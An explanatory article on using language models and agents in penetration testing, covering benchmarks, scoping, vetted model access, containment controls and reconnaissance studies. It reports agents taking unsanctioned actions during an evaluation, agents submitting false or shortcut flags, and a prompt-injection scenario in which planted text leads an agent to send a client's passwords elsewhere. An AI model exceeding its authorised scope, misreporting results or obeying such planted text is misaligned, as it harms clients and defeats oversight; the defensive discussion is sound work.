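# Generative AI in early security assessments and its limits on complex targets

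## Security assessments, language models and what makes a target complex

A security assessment measures how well a computer system, a network or a whole organisation meets its security objectives. In many assessments, the owner authorises specialists to attack the target so that it can fix the weaknesses they find before criminals use them. Since 2023, researchers and testers have used generative AI in this work, mainly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and code in response to a request. The literature has grown quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes two papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

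Many people believe these models help most early in an assessment and become less useful as the target becomes more complex. That claim is too vague to check without specifying which assessment, which part of it, what kind of AI system and what "complex" means.

### Four kinds of assessment

The simplest security assessment is the vulnerability scan. A scanner finds the machines on a network, identifies their operating systems and applications, and checks these against a database of known weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends regular scans between deeper tests because scans are fast and largely automatic (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). Scans need few rules, though a careless one can slow a network or crash an old machine.

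A vulnerability scan produces a list of possible weaknesses, each with a risk level, which an expert has to interpret. Scanners report many weaknesses that do not exist. They also rate each weakness separately, so three minor ones that together give an attacker access to the payroll database are all still rated "low risk". The ratings do not reflect what a system is used for, either. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a file server that a scanner marks down for sending passwords unencrypted, although the organisation uses it only for anonymous public downloads and nobody enters a password.

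A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into named systems to find and prove weaknesses. The testers use real attack techniques, and in most tests they look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. Because an attack can break a working system, management first approves written rules that set the scope (the systems and actions the owner has authorised), the permitted hours and any forbidden techniques. At the end, the testers give the owner a report of findings (weaknesses supported by evidence that they exist and matter), with risk ratings and advice on repair.

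*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of security assessments that must fit into a single week at about 71%, and the typical price at $2,500 to $50,000. It also separates tests by what the testers know at the start. In a black-box test they know nothing about the inside of the system, in a grey-box test they know some of it, and in a white-box test they know everything, including the source code. The AI systems it compares all work black-box.

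A red-team exercise is an authorised imitation of a particular attacker, which also tests whether the organisation detects the attack and responds. NIST's glossary describes a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, and specifies no duration. A penetration tester does good work by proving many weaknesses, whereas a red team may use only one and spend its effort on staying unnoticed. The owner learns how far the attacker got and when, if ever, the defenders noticed.

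Regulated financial firms use a formal version called the threat-led penetration test. Despite its name, it is a red-team exercise, built on intelligence about real attackers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the EU's rules for these tests, and the European Central Bank's handbook, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), explains how to run them. Preparation takes up to six months. An outside provider then spends about four weeks gathering intelligence on the bank and its likely attackers before the testers attack for at least twelve weeks.

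The testers attack live production systems, and only a small control team at the bank knows about the test. If the testers get stuck, the control team can, with the authority's agreement, give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test the later stages. The test has no pass or fail result. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders each write a report and replay the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs. The ECB treats three years between tests as normal because they cost so much. Buyers can confuse these tests with conventional penetration tests because both names include the word "penetration". The European Commission points out that conventional tests often examine one system in isolation and do not follow a targeted attack through an institution's people, processes and technology.

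### One test from start to finish

Tarnholt, an invented wholesaler of kitchen fittings, has 400 staff, a web shop, a supplier portal and an office network. It has bought a one-week penetration test.

The tester begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out what systems, services, people and technologies the target has. She looks up Tarnholt's internet addresses, scans them for machines that respond, and reads job adverts that mention the accounting package. She finds the supplier portal, which the IT manager believed he had switched off. Then she looks for weaknesses by comparing the software versions on those machines with public databases of known flaws and manually checking what no scanner covers. She finds that the portal's software is two years out of date.

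Reconnaissance and finding weaknesses, the two stages before any break-in, make up the initial assessment. They match what Scarfone and colleagues call the discovery phase.

The tester exploits the flaw in the portal and gains a foothold, the first machine or account inside the target that she controls. The account has few rights, so she looks for higher privileges and finds a careless setting that lets her become administrator of that one server. A password stored there also opens the warehouse system, and from that system she reaches the file server that holds the payroll. Going from one compromised machine or account to others inside the network is called lateral movement. The whole sequence, in which each step depends on earlier ones, is an attack chain. Reporting comes last in the contract, but the tester has to keep a log throughout the week because she can't prove what she did without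 it.

However, the stages can repeat. In the guide by Scarfone and colleagues, an arrow leads from the attack phase back to discovery. From the portal server, Tarnholt's tester can see forty machines that are invisible from the internet, so reconnaissance starts again. The "early" tasks return on day four, with more to keep track of and more to break. An AI system that sorts scan results well may therefore still be useful late in a test, but if it loses a password it found two days earlier, it may fail even though every task was easy.

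### Chat assistants and agents

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. With a chat assistant, the human tester carries out the actions. She pastes in a scan result, reads the suggestion, decides whether to follow it, runs the command herself and pastes back the result. PentestGPT, one of the first language-model systems built for security testing, worked this way, as He and colleagues describe.

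An agent is a language model that runs tools, reads the results and chooses its next action in a loop, perhaps hundreds of times before it reports anything. A person using an assistant sees each command before it reaches Tarnholt's server, but a person using an agent does so only if somebody has built in a stop. A buyer can learn little from the label "agent" alone, because its meaning varies. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* that some papers use it for a single model with a tool, and others for a whole team of planners, executors and critics.

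The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies tools, such as a port scanner or a browser, and often a plan, kept as a list or tree of open leads. It may also supply helper agents and check after each failure whether the tool or the plan was at fault. The scaffold also manages memory, because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context, which includes its record of the work so far. Scans of forty machines produce a lot of text. When the record outgrows the context, the scaffold has to shorten or drop something, and a summary can leave out an important password. Some scaffolds therefore store the plan outside the model. Others split the work among helpers, each of which starts with an almost empty record.

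An agent's success rate depends on both the model and the scaffold around it. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five scaffolds on XBOW, a set of 104 web-security tasks. The scaffolds completed between 27% and 39% of the tasks with the older model GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The weakest scaffold with GPT-5 narrowly beat the strongest with GPT-4o, but the gap between the weakest and strongest scaffolds was 12 points with GPT-4o and nine with GPT-5. Both models are well behind those of late 2026. A success rate is nearly useless unless it is reported with the model, the scaffold and the date.

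### Five kinds of complexity

"Complex" can mean at least five things about a target, and one can measure each of them separately.

**The length of the attack chain** is the number of steps that depend on one another. Deng and colleagues put the XBOW tasks at one to three steps, and successful attacks on GOAD, a simulated company network of five machines, at five to ten. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and gets only one try, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$, so longer chains are less likely to succeed. At 95% per step, the chance of success is 86% for three steps, 60% for ten and 19% for thirty-two. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attackers improve their odds by retrying and taking detours, while an early mistake can make later steps more likely to fail.

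**Number of machines and possible routes.** If each of $n$ machines can reach every other, there are $n(n-1)$ possible moves between them, which is 20 for five machines and 1,560 for Tarnholt's forty. Most lead nowhere. Similarly, *Shell or Nothing* (2025) notes that a single real server typically runs several services, most of which have no easily exploitable weakness. A tester spends much of the week ruling out these moves and services.

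**The target's state can change during the test.** A successful attack can alter the network's security, and what is open to attack shifts as the attacker advances. The network also changes for other reasons, such as when a password expires or an administrator installs an update. One could measure this by counting the facts in the tester's notes that have become false by the end of the test.

**Active defenders** are people or software that notice an attack and respond, for instance by blocking an address or locking an account. Useful measures are the share of the tester's actions that raise an alert and the time until somebody reacts. Defenders can also interfere with the AI itself. Cloak Honey Trap, a system described by He and colleagues, plants misleading text for an attacking agent to read, so that it follows false leads and uses up its budget.

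**Some flaws depend on what the business intends.** Suppose Tarnholt's portal lets a supplier both change its bank details and approve the change. The software does what the programmer wrote, so only someone who knows that Tarnholt wants a second person to approve such changes can see the flaw. This kind is the hardest to measure, but a fair proxy is the number of company rules a tester must learn before she can distinguish flaws from intended behavior.

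These kinds of complexity need not rise together. A network of 500 office computers that share one administrator password has many machines, but an attack on it takes very few steps. Tarnholt's approval flaw sits on one machine, takes one step to exploit and is hidden even without a defender. A puzzle may require a dozen steps on a machine that nobody else uses. A single step can also be very hard. Human solving times vary by a factor of 747 across the 40 puzzles of Cybench, a widely used test set. So when an AI system does worse on a "more complex" target, it matters which kind of complexity increased. If an experiment adds machines and defenders at once, researchers cannot tell which of the two caused a drop in success.

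### Puzzles, ranges and live networks

Most evidence about AI in this field comes from capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges rather than the live networks of working companies. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle with a known solution and a clear sign of success, usually finding a secret string called the "flag". (The ECB also uses "flag" for an objective of a threat-led test, such as compromising the integrity of a particular system.) A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, built for practice or measurement. One example is The Last Ones, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, divided into nine milestones so that an agent earns credit for partial progress. A live network is one that a company's staff are using during the test.

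| Kind of complexity | Capture-the-flag task | Cyber range | Live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack chain | Often short: 1–3 steps in XBOW | Long by design: 5–10 steps in GOAD, 32 in The Last Ones | Unknown in advance; there may be none |
| Machines and routes | Usually one machine, named in advance | Several, with at least one working route | Everything in scope, most of it irrelevant |
| Changing state | Mainly from the solver's own actions | The same, unless the builder simulates users | Also from staff, updates and expiring passwords |
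| Active defenders | Normally none | Optional | Whatever the company has |
| Business intent | Little or none | Little | Rules that may exist only in employees' heads |

The solver of a puzzle knows that a weakness exists and so has reason to keep trying, whereas a real server may have no weakness to find. Puzzle scores can also overstate an agent's ability. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traces runs by six models and classes a median of 62% of the captured flags in Cybench as genuine, against 86% in CTFTiny, a set of 50 puzzles; the agents got the rest by shortcuts. He and colleagues report another study, which compared fixed puzzle sets with live competitions and found 71 cases in which an agent had recalled an answer from its training. Puzzles also have a scoring program that immediately rejects false flags, which a live network lacks. This matters because eight of the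 13 open-source systems that Peng and colleagues tested reported a false flag at least once.

Some skill does carry over. STRIATUM-CTF, an agent in the survey by He and colleagues, solved 86.7% of a set of 15 puzzles and then came first among 22 teams at a university competition, but that competition also consisted of puzzles. PentestAgent completed 74.2% of the tasks on its developers' own benchmark and 21% on a shared one, so even a change of test set can sharply lower a score.

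Ranges close part of the gap, since the agent has to find its way among machines and link its steps. But the builder has ensured that a route exists, and no real business depends on the machines. GOAD leaves out time pressure and attempts to deceive employees. *StealthCup* (2025), a competition in which experienced testers tried to evade intrusion detection on a realistic company network, simulated no ordinary user activity, so it could not properly test detectors that learn what normal behaviour looks like. Even *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), whose own agent had won puzzle competitions, warns that those wins do not guarantee that it will be as effective in production, where business context matters and adversaries adapt.

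Failing a test doesn't mean an agent would fail against a real target either. An agent that gets stuck halfway through a demanding range might still break into Tarnholt, where the portal is two years out of date and nobody reads the alerts. Falling scores can also come from harder tests rather than weaker systems. He et al. averaged the best reported results on each year's new benchmarks and got 30% for 2023 (from a single benchmark), 25% for 2024, and under 15% for 2025 and 2026. The models improved throughout those years, but the tests moved from isolated puzzles towards real software flaws and whole networks.

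## Deciding what the AI may do before testing starts

Benchmark scores are little help in deciding how freely an agent should work on a network that Tarnholt's staff are using. Tarnholt and the tester have to agree on that in writing before the week begins. They settle authorisation and scope first, then how much the AI may do without asking, which model it runs on, where Tarnholt's data may go and what stops the test. Each decision limits the next, since an agent that has to exploit weaknesses needs a model that won't refuse to, and the choice of model largely determines who stores the data. Sometimes they have to revise an earlier decision because of a later one. If Tarnholt has promised its customers that their data will stay in the country, and no suitable model runs there, they have to reduce what the AI does.

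### Authorisation and scope

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so the tester needs a signature from someone with authority over the systems. One signature may not be enough. Tarnholt's web shop, for example, runs on a hosting company's machines, and Tarnholt can't give permission on that company's behalf. The testing firm PTP (2024) includes authorisation from all parties in its planning checklist.

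The developer of a hosted model also sets conditions. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, allows security testing only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, and its abuse policy also covers work "in excess of granted authorization". An agent that strays from the web shop into the hosting company's own systems could therefore put the tester in breach of two contracts.

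The client should also know that AI is involved. CREST, an industry body that accredits security-testing firms, published principles in 2026 under which firms tell clients about any AI use that may affect the service, their data or their risk. In *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?*, Kucinic, head of operations at the Canadian testing firm Packetlabs, says clients can ask for a test without AI, but the firm then rescopes the work and quotes a new price.

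The scope for an AI agent has to list systems and actions precisely and specify what happens when the agent finds something that isn't on the list. When a scope is vague, a human tester uses common sense. If she finds a machine that seems to belong to another company, she calls the client, but nobody should count on an agent to do the same.

### Four ways of dividing the work

The most cautious arrangement is to have the AI answer only single questions. For example, the tester asks a chat assistant what an unfamiliar error message means. She can tolerate a fair number of wrong answers because she checks each one before acting. The work is slow, though, because she still does everything between questions herself.

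She can also delegate subtasks, such as sorting the scan results of forty machines by software version. This works well when checking the result is much quicker than doing the job. If $d$ is the time the job takes by hand, $c$ the time to check the AI's version and $p$ the chance that she has to redo it, delegating saves time when $c + pd < d$. Suppose sorting takes three hours by hand and half an hour to check. If she has to redo one job in four, delegating takes an hour and a quarter on average. Delegating wouldn't save time on deciding whether suppliers should be able to approve their own bank details, because she could check the AI's answer only by working it out herself. The formula assumes that her check catches the errors.

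Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, reports that practitioners gain most from AI on tasks where they can review the output and show evidence for it. They are more cautious about using it for core testing and on production systems. In CREST's survey of testing providers, *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning and enumeration (listing the services and accounts on a system).

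With joint decisions, the agent runs the loop and proposes each important step, and the tester approves or rejects it. This suits exploitation on a live system, where one bad command can interrupt deliveries. "The AI guard rail is me," said a participant in a CREST roundtable that Jones describes. But a tester can review only so many actions. If an agent proposes 300 a day and each takes a minute to judge properly, reviewing them takes five hours, and by the afternoon she is probably clicking "yes" without reading. She should review only the actions that could do harm and leave the rest to fixed rules.

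Finally, she can delegate a goal, such as "get from the internet to the payroll server", and leave the route to the agent. The agent can work through the night and try routes that she has no time for. There's a good case for this on a copy of the web shop, where mistakes do little harm, but on the live network the agent may do damage before anyone reads the log. Only 9% of the providers in CREST's survey reported autonomous, agent-based testing.

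A single test can mix all four. Tarnholt's tester delegates scanning and sorting to the agent, decides with it about break-ins, and asks it single questions when she gets to the company's business rules.

### Which model

A frontier model with its default safeguards is the easiest to obtain. It runs on the developer's servers and combines training to refuse dangerous requests with classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse. But a penetration tester does much the same things as a criminal. Anthropic decided to block penetration testing, red teaming, exploitation and lateral movement by default on its Claude Fable 5 model. It acknowledged that these are also part of security professionals' daily work, and that the difference lies in who is acting and with what authorisation. A model can't establish that from a prompt, since anyone can claim to have permission.

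Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across frontier models. Besides losing time, an agent that meets a refusal overnight may drop that line of attack, and a careless summary may then record "no weakness found". The tester should log such cases as untested.

Vetted access addresses this by checking the customer. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers as of November 2026. OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue for defensive work such as sorting reported weaknesses and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and red teaming. It is open only to organisations and gives them access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval. The reduced refusals stay off until somebody switches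 them on, so an approved tester may still get the standard safeguards without realising why.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the middle one, Red Team Access, is for testing firms and in-house red teams. A firm must show evidence such as a recent public credit for reporting a software flaw, or an accreditation like CREST's. A smaller firm can instead offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or redacted report. All of them must have strong login security, background checks and control over outbound network traffic.

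Approval to test a firm's own systems doesn't cover its clients' systems. Anthropic requires a separate application for client work, and the client usually receives only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. The target processing time is two weeks for Red Team Access and about one week for the second step, but Red Team Access currently takes longer because of demand. A firm that applies after Tarnholt has signed won't be approved in time for a one-week test. OpenAI permits tests of other people's systems with explicit authorisation, but it also restricts Daybreak to internal use and directs customer-facing work to a partner programme. A testing firm would be wise to get written confirmation of which rule applies to its contracts.

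Both companies warn that vetted users will still encounter some refusals. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and OpenAI bars even trusted users from data exfiltration (moving data out of the target) and destructive testing.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters have been published, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. No outside classifier interrupts the work, although the model may still refuse because of its training. Open-weight models are weaker than closed ones, but the gap has shrunk. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

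| | Hosted, default safeguards | Hosted, vetted access | Open-weight, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | High, but blocked for much offensive work | Highest, with some security-specialised models | Four to seven months behind in mid-2026 |
| Refusals | Frequent once exploitation begins | Fewer, but some remain | Only those from the model's own training |
| Confidentiality | Data goes to the developer | Data goes to the developer, which normally keeps it | Data stays on the firm's machines |
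| Cost | Usage fees and time lost to refusals | Usage fees, vetting and stricter security | Hardware and people to run it |

Whether a local model is cheaper depends on how many tests the firm runs. If a suitable server costs $200,000 and saves $500 in usage fees per test, the firm needs 400 tests to recover the price, not counting maintenance. Usage fees may not be the largest cost, though. Jones found that reduced manual effort doesn't translate directly into savings, because firms also have to pay for developers, validation and review.

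For Tarnholt, a firm that already has vetted access should probably use it. But the portal's software is two years out of date, so a model a few months behind the frontier may be good enough to find a way in. This makes the case for the local option stronger than it would seem from a capability ranking.

### Where the client's data goes

A penetration test collects sensitive company information, such as passwords, source code, network maps, and screenshots of payroll. An AI agent has to read at least some of it, and using a hosted model means sending that information to the model's developer.

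Vetted access tends to bring more record-keeping. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention so that it can watch for misuse. Some organisations are exempt for internal use, but a testing firm shouldn't assume that the exemption extends to clients. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which is a separate arrangement. Tarnholt should ask how long the developer keeps the text, who may read it, in which country, and whether anyone may train a model on it. CREST expects firms to tell clients about training and cross-border transfers without being asked. Packetlabs goes further and keeps AI processing in the client's region. Kucinic writes that when no compliant service is available for part of the work, the firm does that part without AI.

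The tester can also send less data to the model. When she finds a password, the scaffold can store it locally and give the model only a label, such as "password 3". The model selects where to try password 3, and the scaffold fills in the real one when it runs the command. At the end, the tester doesn't need AI for the payroll server. She can use a file listing to prove that she reached it, without reading the salaries.

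### Limits outside the model

An instruction to stay within certain addresses is text in the model's context. A summary of that context can omit the instruction, the model can misapply it, and later text can outweigh it. In all three cases, a firewall still blocks connections to other addresses. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed in August that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during a cyber evaluation. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

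The basic control is a network allow-list, which permits connections to named addresses and blocks all others. Tarnholt's would contain the systems in scope, the model developer's service and a local store of testing tools, so the agent doesn't need the open internet. The list only filters connections from the agent's machine. Once the agent has a foothold on the portal server, that server makes the next connection, and the tester's firewall can't detect its destination. From then on, she needs a filter on the channel into the server, a matching rule on Tarnholt's firewall, or her own approval for every command.

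An allow-list also doesn't restrict what the agent does at a permitted address, where it could still delete the order database. Narrow credentials reduce this risk. The agent gets test accounts that have only the rights it needs and expire on Friday evening, and it never gets the tester's own login. It should need approval to use any password it finds during the test, because nobody chose what access that password gives.

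Rate limits protect fragile systems without slowing the tester much, since five requests a second still allows 18,000 an hour. But if Tarnholt locks accounts after five failed logins, even a slow agent can lock out the whole accounts department one person at a time, so the tester also has to cap failed logins per account.

The scaffold should write the tester's log somewhere the agent can't edit, with the time, command, target and approver of each action.

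Stopping the test must not require the model's cooperation either. The tester can disable the agent's network connection and accounts, which works even if the model doesn't respond to a typed "stop". But programs the agent has already started on Tarnholt's servers may keep running, so the tester needs a list of them for the clean-up.

All of this matters more because the agent reads text written by strangers. Web pages, error messages and documents on the target enter its context, and a language model can't reliably distinguish them from its operator's instructions. Prompt injection exploits this with hidden instructions that manipulate the AI. Defenders can plant them, as Cloak Honey Trap does with its false leads, but innocent text can have the same effect. Suppose the portal server holds an old instruction for administrators to copy the configuration files to a former hosting company before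 making changes. An agent might follow it and send Tarnholt's passwords to another business.

The scaffold can mark everything from the target as untrusted. Alternatively, one model can read the pages and pass only structured facts, such as a machine's name and software version, to the model that acts. Both measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Even if both failed, the allow-list would stop the copy to the hosting company.

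### CREST's accreditation

Most buyers can't inspect these arrangements themselves. On 28 July 2026, CREST opened applications for its first accreditation of AI-enabled services (Simpson, 2026). The accreditation is based on two additions to CREST's standards. Domain 7, on responsible AI use, is part of the general requirements for all accredited companies, while Annex B, on AI-enabled penetration testing, is optional. CREST emails the full text to anyone who fills in the form on its *Our Accreditation Standards* page.

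According to Kucinic, Annex B requires a firm to define where AI fits into its testing method, keep it within the authorised scope, protect client data and control any attack material the AI generates. Qualified testers must validate the findings and set their severity, and an expert must review every report before the client sees it. The annex excludes fully autonomous offensive AI, which presumably rules out leaving an agent to pursue a goal unattended overnight. Domain 7 applies even to AI that only summarises client information, so it covers a tester who pastes one of Tarnholt's logs into a chat window.

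CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that CREST can enforce the rules through its existing complaints and discipline processes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that the first group of accredited firms has ten members, including Packetlabs. With so few accredited, buyers can infer little from a firm's lack of accreditation. Accreditation is decent evidence that a firm controls its AI, but the requirements concern governance rather than skill, so a buyer still has to ask which model the firm uses and how well it performs. CREST is still preparing its AI requirements for threat-led tests.

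### A permission sheet for Tarnholt

The decisions fit on a page. Tarnholt's sheet might look like this:

**Permission for an AI-assisted penetration test**

**Authorised by:** Tarnholt's managing director. The web shop's hosting company has agreed in a separate letter.

**Period:** Monday 08:00 to Friday 18:00. The agent runs only while the tester is on duty.

**Systems:** the web shop and the office network, as in the attached address list.

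The testing firm uses a hosted model through its vetted access, with approval for client work. The model's developer keeps the text it receives for the period stated in the contract. The firm does not send passwords, salaries or customer names to the model.

The AI may collect public information about Tarnholt without asking, and may scan Tarnholt's own addresses at no more than five requests a second. It also doesn't need to ask before comparing software versions with public lists of known flaws, or before drafting notes and report text for the tester.

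The AI needs the tester's approval each time before it exploits a weakness, uses a password or account found during the test, moves from one machine to another, uploads a file, or changes a setting.

The AI needs approval from the tester and the IT manager before it tests a system that isn't on the list or touches the warehouse system during delivery hours.

The AI must not overload or shut down any system. It must not alter or delete business data, or copy it out of the network. It also must not contact staff, suppliers or customers, or connect to any address outside the allow-list.

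The test stops if the web shop's response time doubles, the agent tries to reach a blocked address, logging fails, or anyone sees signs of a real intruder. The tester and the IT manager can each cut the agent's connection without consulting the other.

On the first morning, the scan finds the supplier portal, which isn't on the list because the IT manager thought he had switched it off. Following the rule about missing systems, the agent records the address and goes no further. The tester rings the IT manager, he adds the portal by email, and she extends the allow-list. Without the rule, the agent would have either skipped the portal, which is the weakest machine at Tarnholt, or attacked it without approval.

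## Reconnaissance: collecting and sorting information about the target

The phone call about the supplier portal dealt with one address. Tarnholt's tester has several hundred more entries from the same morning's searches, and she doesn't know what most of them are. Some are duplicates, some no longer exist and some belong to other companies. Before she attacks anything, she has to work out, mostly by reading, which ones deserve a closer look.

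### From public records to a ranking

Ordinary programs collect the information. A port scanner, for example, tries a machine's ports (the numbered entry points to its services) and records which ones respond. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on separate stages of a penetration test. It used a fixed set of tools to collect the open ports, software versions and web pages, then gave the models the results. An agent can also choose which tool to run next. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes agents that split reconnaissance into subtasks and combine new results with stored knowledge.

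The tester usually starts with public information because she can gather it without touching Tarnholt's machines. Domain registrations, job adverts and staff posts on technical forums contain clues that a model can pick out. Public logs of website certificates are especially useful because they can list sites that Tarnholt set up years ago and forgot.

The model then merges the lists. One server may appear as a bare address in the first list, as "shop-old" in the next and as "legacy web, ask Henrik" in Tarnholt's own inventory. A short script can remove exact duplicates, but no simple rule links these three entries, so a language model helps here.

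The model also reads scanner output, which can run to many pages for a single machine. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) lists picking out the relevant ports from long scan results among a model's reconnaissance tasks. If the client provides configuration files, as it might in a grey-box or white-box test, the model can check the firewall rules for problems, such as a rule that opens an administration page to the internet.

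From all this, the model infers what each system is for. For example, a login page with a field for a supplier number probably belongs to a supplier portal. The tester should ask for the evidence behind each guess so that she can challenge it. Finally, the model ranks which machines to examine first, based on whether they are reachable from the internet, how old their software is and what data they might hold.

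### Why most of this suits a language model

Reconnaissance produces a lot of text, much of it in formats that are common in models' training data, because a scanner prints its results in the same layout for everyone. The tester can check most answers in a minute or two by looking up a registration or opening a web page. Wrong guesses also do little damage, because the tester loses only ten minutes if the model shortlists an uninteresting machine.

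But these checks are easy only for someone who knows what to look for. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* describes a June 2023 test in which four people, three of whom had never written code, tried to solve hacking exercises with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The paper concludes that a model can help novices produce working commands faster, but that novices are poorly equipped to spot its false answers.

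A wrong guess is harmless only if it adds an entry to the list. If the model leaves out an important machine, the tester has no entry to check and may never look at that machine.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the sorting is harder than it looks. They built 12 vulnerable web systems and had three experienced testers work out the right answers for each stage. To score a model's list of possible weaknesses $M$ against the experts' list $E$, they used the Jaccard similarity:

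$$J = \frac{|M \cap E|}{|M \cup E|}$$

If each list has ten entries and they share five, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Nine models averaged 0.29 at gathering possible weaknesses. On average, they found 45% of the weaknesses the experts had listed, and 39% of their own entries were right. They scored 0.55 when they only had to decide which weaknesses on a given list fitted the target, for example by ruling out a Windows-only flaw for a Linux server.

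The models did poorly at deciding what to attack next. Yang and colleagues scored them by multiplying the correlation between the model's ranking and the experts' by the Jaccard overlap of their top choices. The models averaged 0.25, barely better than the 0.245 achieved by sorting the weaknesses by their standard severity scores, which anyone can look up. The three experts agreed almost perfectly with one another (0.98, where 1 is full agreement), which suggests that the ranking was not just a matter of taste.

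The models' highest average in the benchmark was 0.60, for repairing failed attack code, which comes much later in a test. For that task, the model gets an error message showing what went wrong. The comparison is rough because the stages use different scores, but it suggests that quick feedback matters more than whether a task comes early. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would presumably score higher.

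### What testing firms report

CREST's study of AI in penetration testing, published in March 2026, covers 62 providers in 19 countries. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports that 69% were using AI in their tests and 76% had increased their use over the past year. The 76% is presumably a share of the firms that already used AI, since it exceeds 69%.

Simpson (2026), announcing the study, wrote that firms use AI mainly for reporting, reconnaissance and analysis, and rely on people for the riskier stages. In CREST's figures, only about two more of the 62 firms use AI for reporting than for scanning and enumeration. Packetlabs' *CREST Reports on AI in Cybersecurity Assessments* describes how testers use AI to search public information for exposed systems, employee details and supplier risks. Most firms do this with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini,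 and fewer have bought specialised AI testing platforms. Jones suggests this may be because core testing needs more precision and better evidence.

The firms reported that AI gives their staff more time for deeper investigation and lets them cover more ground or finish sooner. Many use the time saved to improve their work rather than lower their prices. The firms also reported variable output, answers that are hard to explain and "false confidence", and they have to spend time reproducing and documenting the AI's results.

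In February 2026, CREST discussed the findings with senior people from its member companies at a roundtable in Abu Dhabi. The attendees described using AI for early tasks such as reconnaissance, enumeration and configuration review, and for reporting and quality checks. Some organisations had shortened their preparatory and reporting phases, in a few cases from weeks to days.

These are practitioners' reports, and nobody ran the same reconnaissance with and without AI to compare what each version missed. The "weeks to days" figure includes report writing and can't describe a test like Tarnholt's, which lasts only one week. It probably comes from large engagements with a lot of paperwork. It isn't a reliable guide for a buyer estimating the saving on a small test.

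*AI pentesting in 2026* (Pentest-Tools.com, 2026) reports similar results from a second survey, which asked 158 practitioners in June 2026 which tasks they used AI for. Of these, 74% used it for scanning and discovery, 37% for exploitation and linking attack steps, and 25% for work after a break-in. The company sells testing software, and it surveyed only people who already used AI tools, so the figures show where those people apply AI but not how common its use is. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes CREST's November survey of 26 providers of threat-led tests, in which reconnaissance also ranked high, second only to reporting and assessment.

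Pentest-Tools.com attributes this to testers using AI where mistakes are easy to catch. That seems right, but it makes the surveys weak evidence of what AI can do. A firm may keep an agent away from exploitation because its insurer objects or the model refuses, even if the agent would do the job well.

### What the early experiments found

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, found that language models were good at single tasks but bad at keeping track of a whole test. It tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines from two training platforms, dividing the known solutions into 182 subtasks. Experienced testers carried out the models' instructions, even obviously mistaken ones, and returned the results without comment.

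| Difficulty | Machines GPT-4 solved | Subtasks GPT-4 completed | Subtasks completed, average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 7 | 55 of 77 (71%) | 47% |
| Medium | 1 of 4 | 30 of 71 (42%) | 28% |
| Hard | 0 of 2 | 10 of 34 (29%) | 20% |

All three models completed nine of the 12 port-scanning subtasks, but they did worse at listing a website's pages and functions. GPT-4 completed eight of the 18 subtasks of this kind, and the other two models completed four each.

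The table also allows a rough estimate of how far GPT-4 got on the machines where it failed. The seven easy machines had an average of 11 subtasks each. If each had exactly 11, the four successes account for 44 of the 55 completed subtasks, which leaves 11 of 33, or a third, for the three failures. The same calculation gives just under a quarter for the medium machines and 29% for the hard ones. So GPT-4 failed more often on harder machines, but it doesn't seem to have got stuck much earlier. Deng and colleagues observed that on the hard machines, the models could begin reconnaissance but struggled to exploit what they had found. Those machines often contained services that only appeared to be vulnerable.

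Lost context was the most common cause of failure, contributing to 74 of 195 failed attempts, while misread scan results contributed to 40. The models also tended to follow their latest lead until it was exhausted and lose track of services found earlier. To counter this, Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT. One model session keeps a written tree of finished and open tasks, and separate sessions write commands and condense scan results. PentestGPT completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 alone. Its successor, PentestGPT v2, addresses the same problem in longer attacks.

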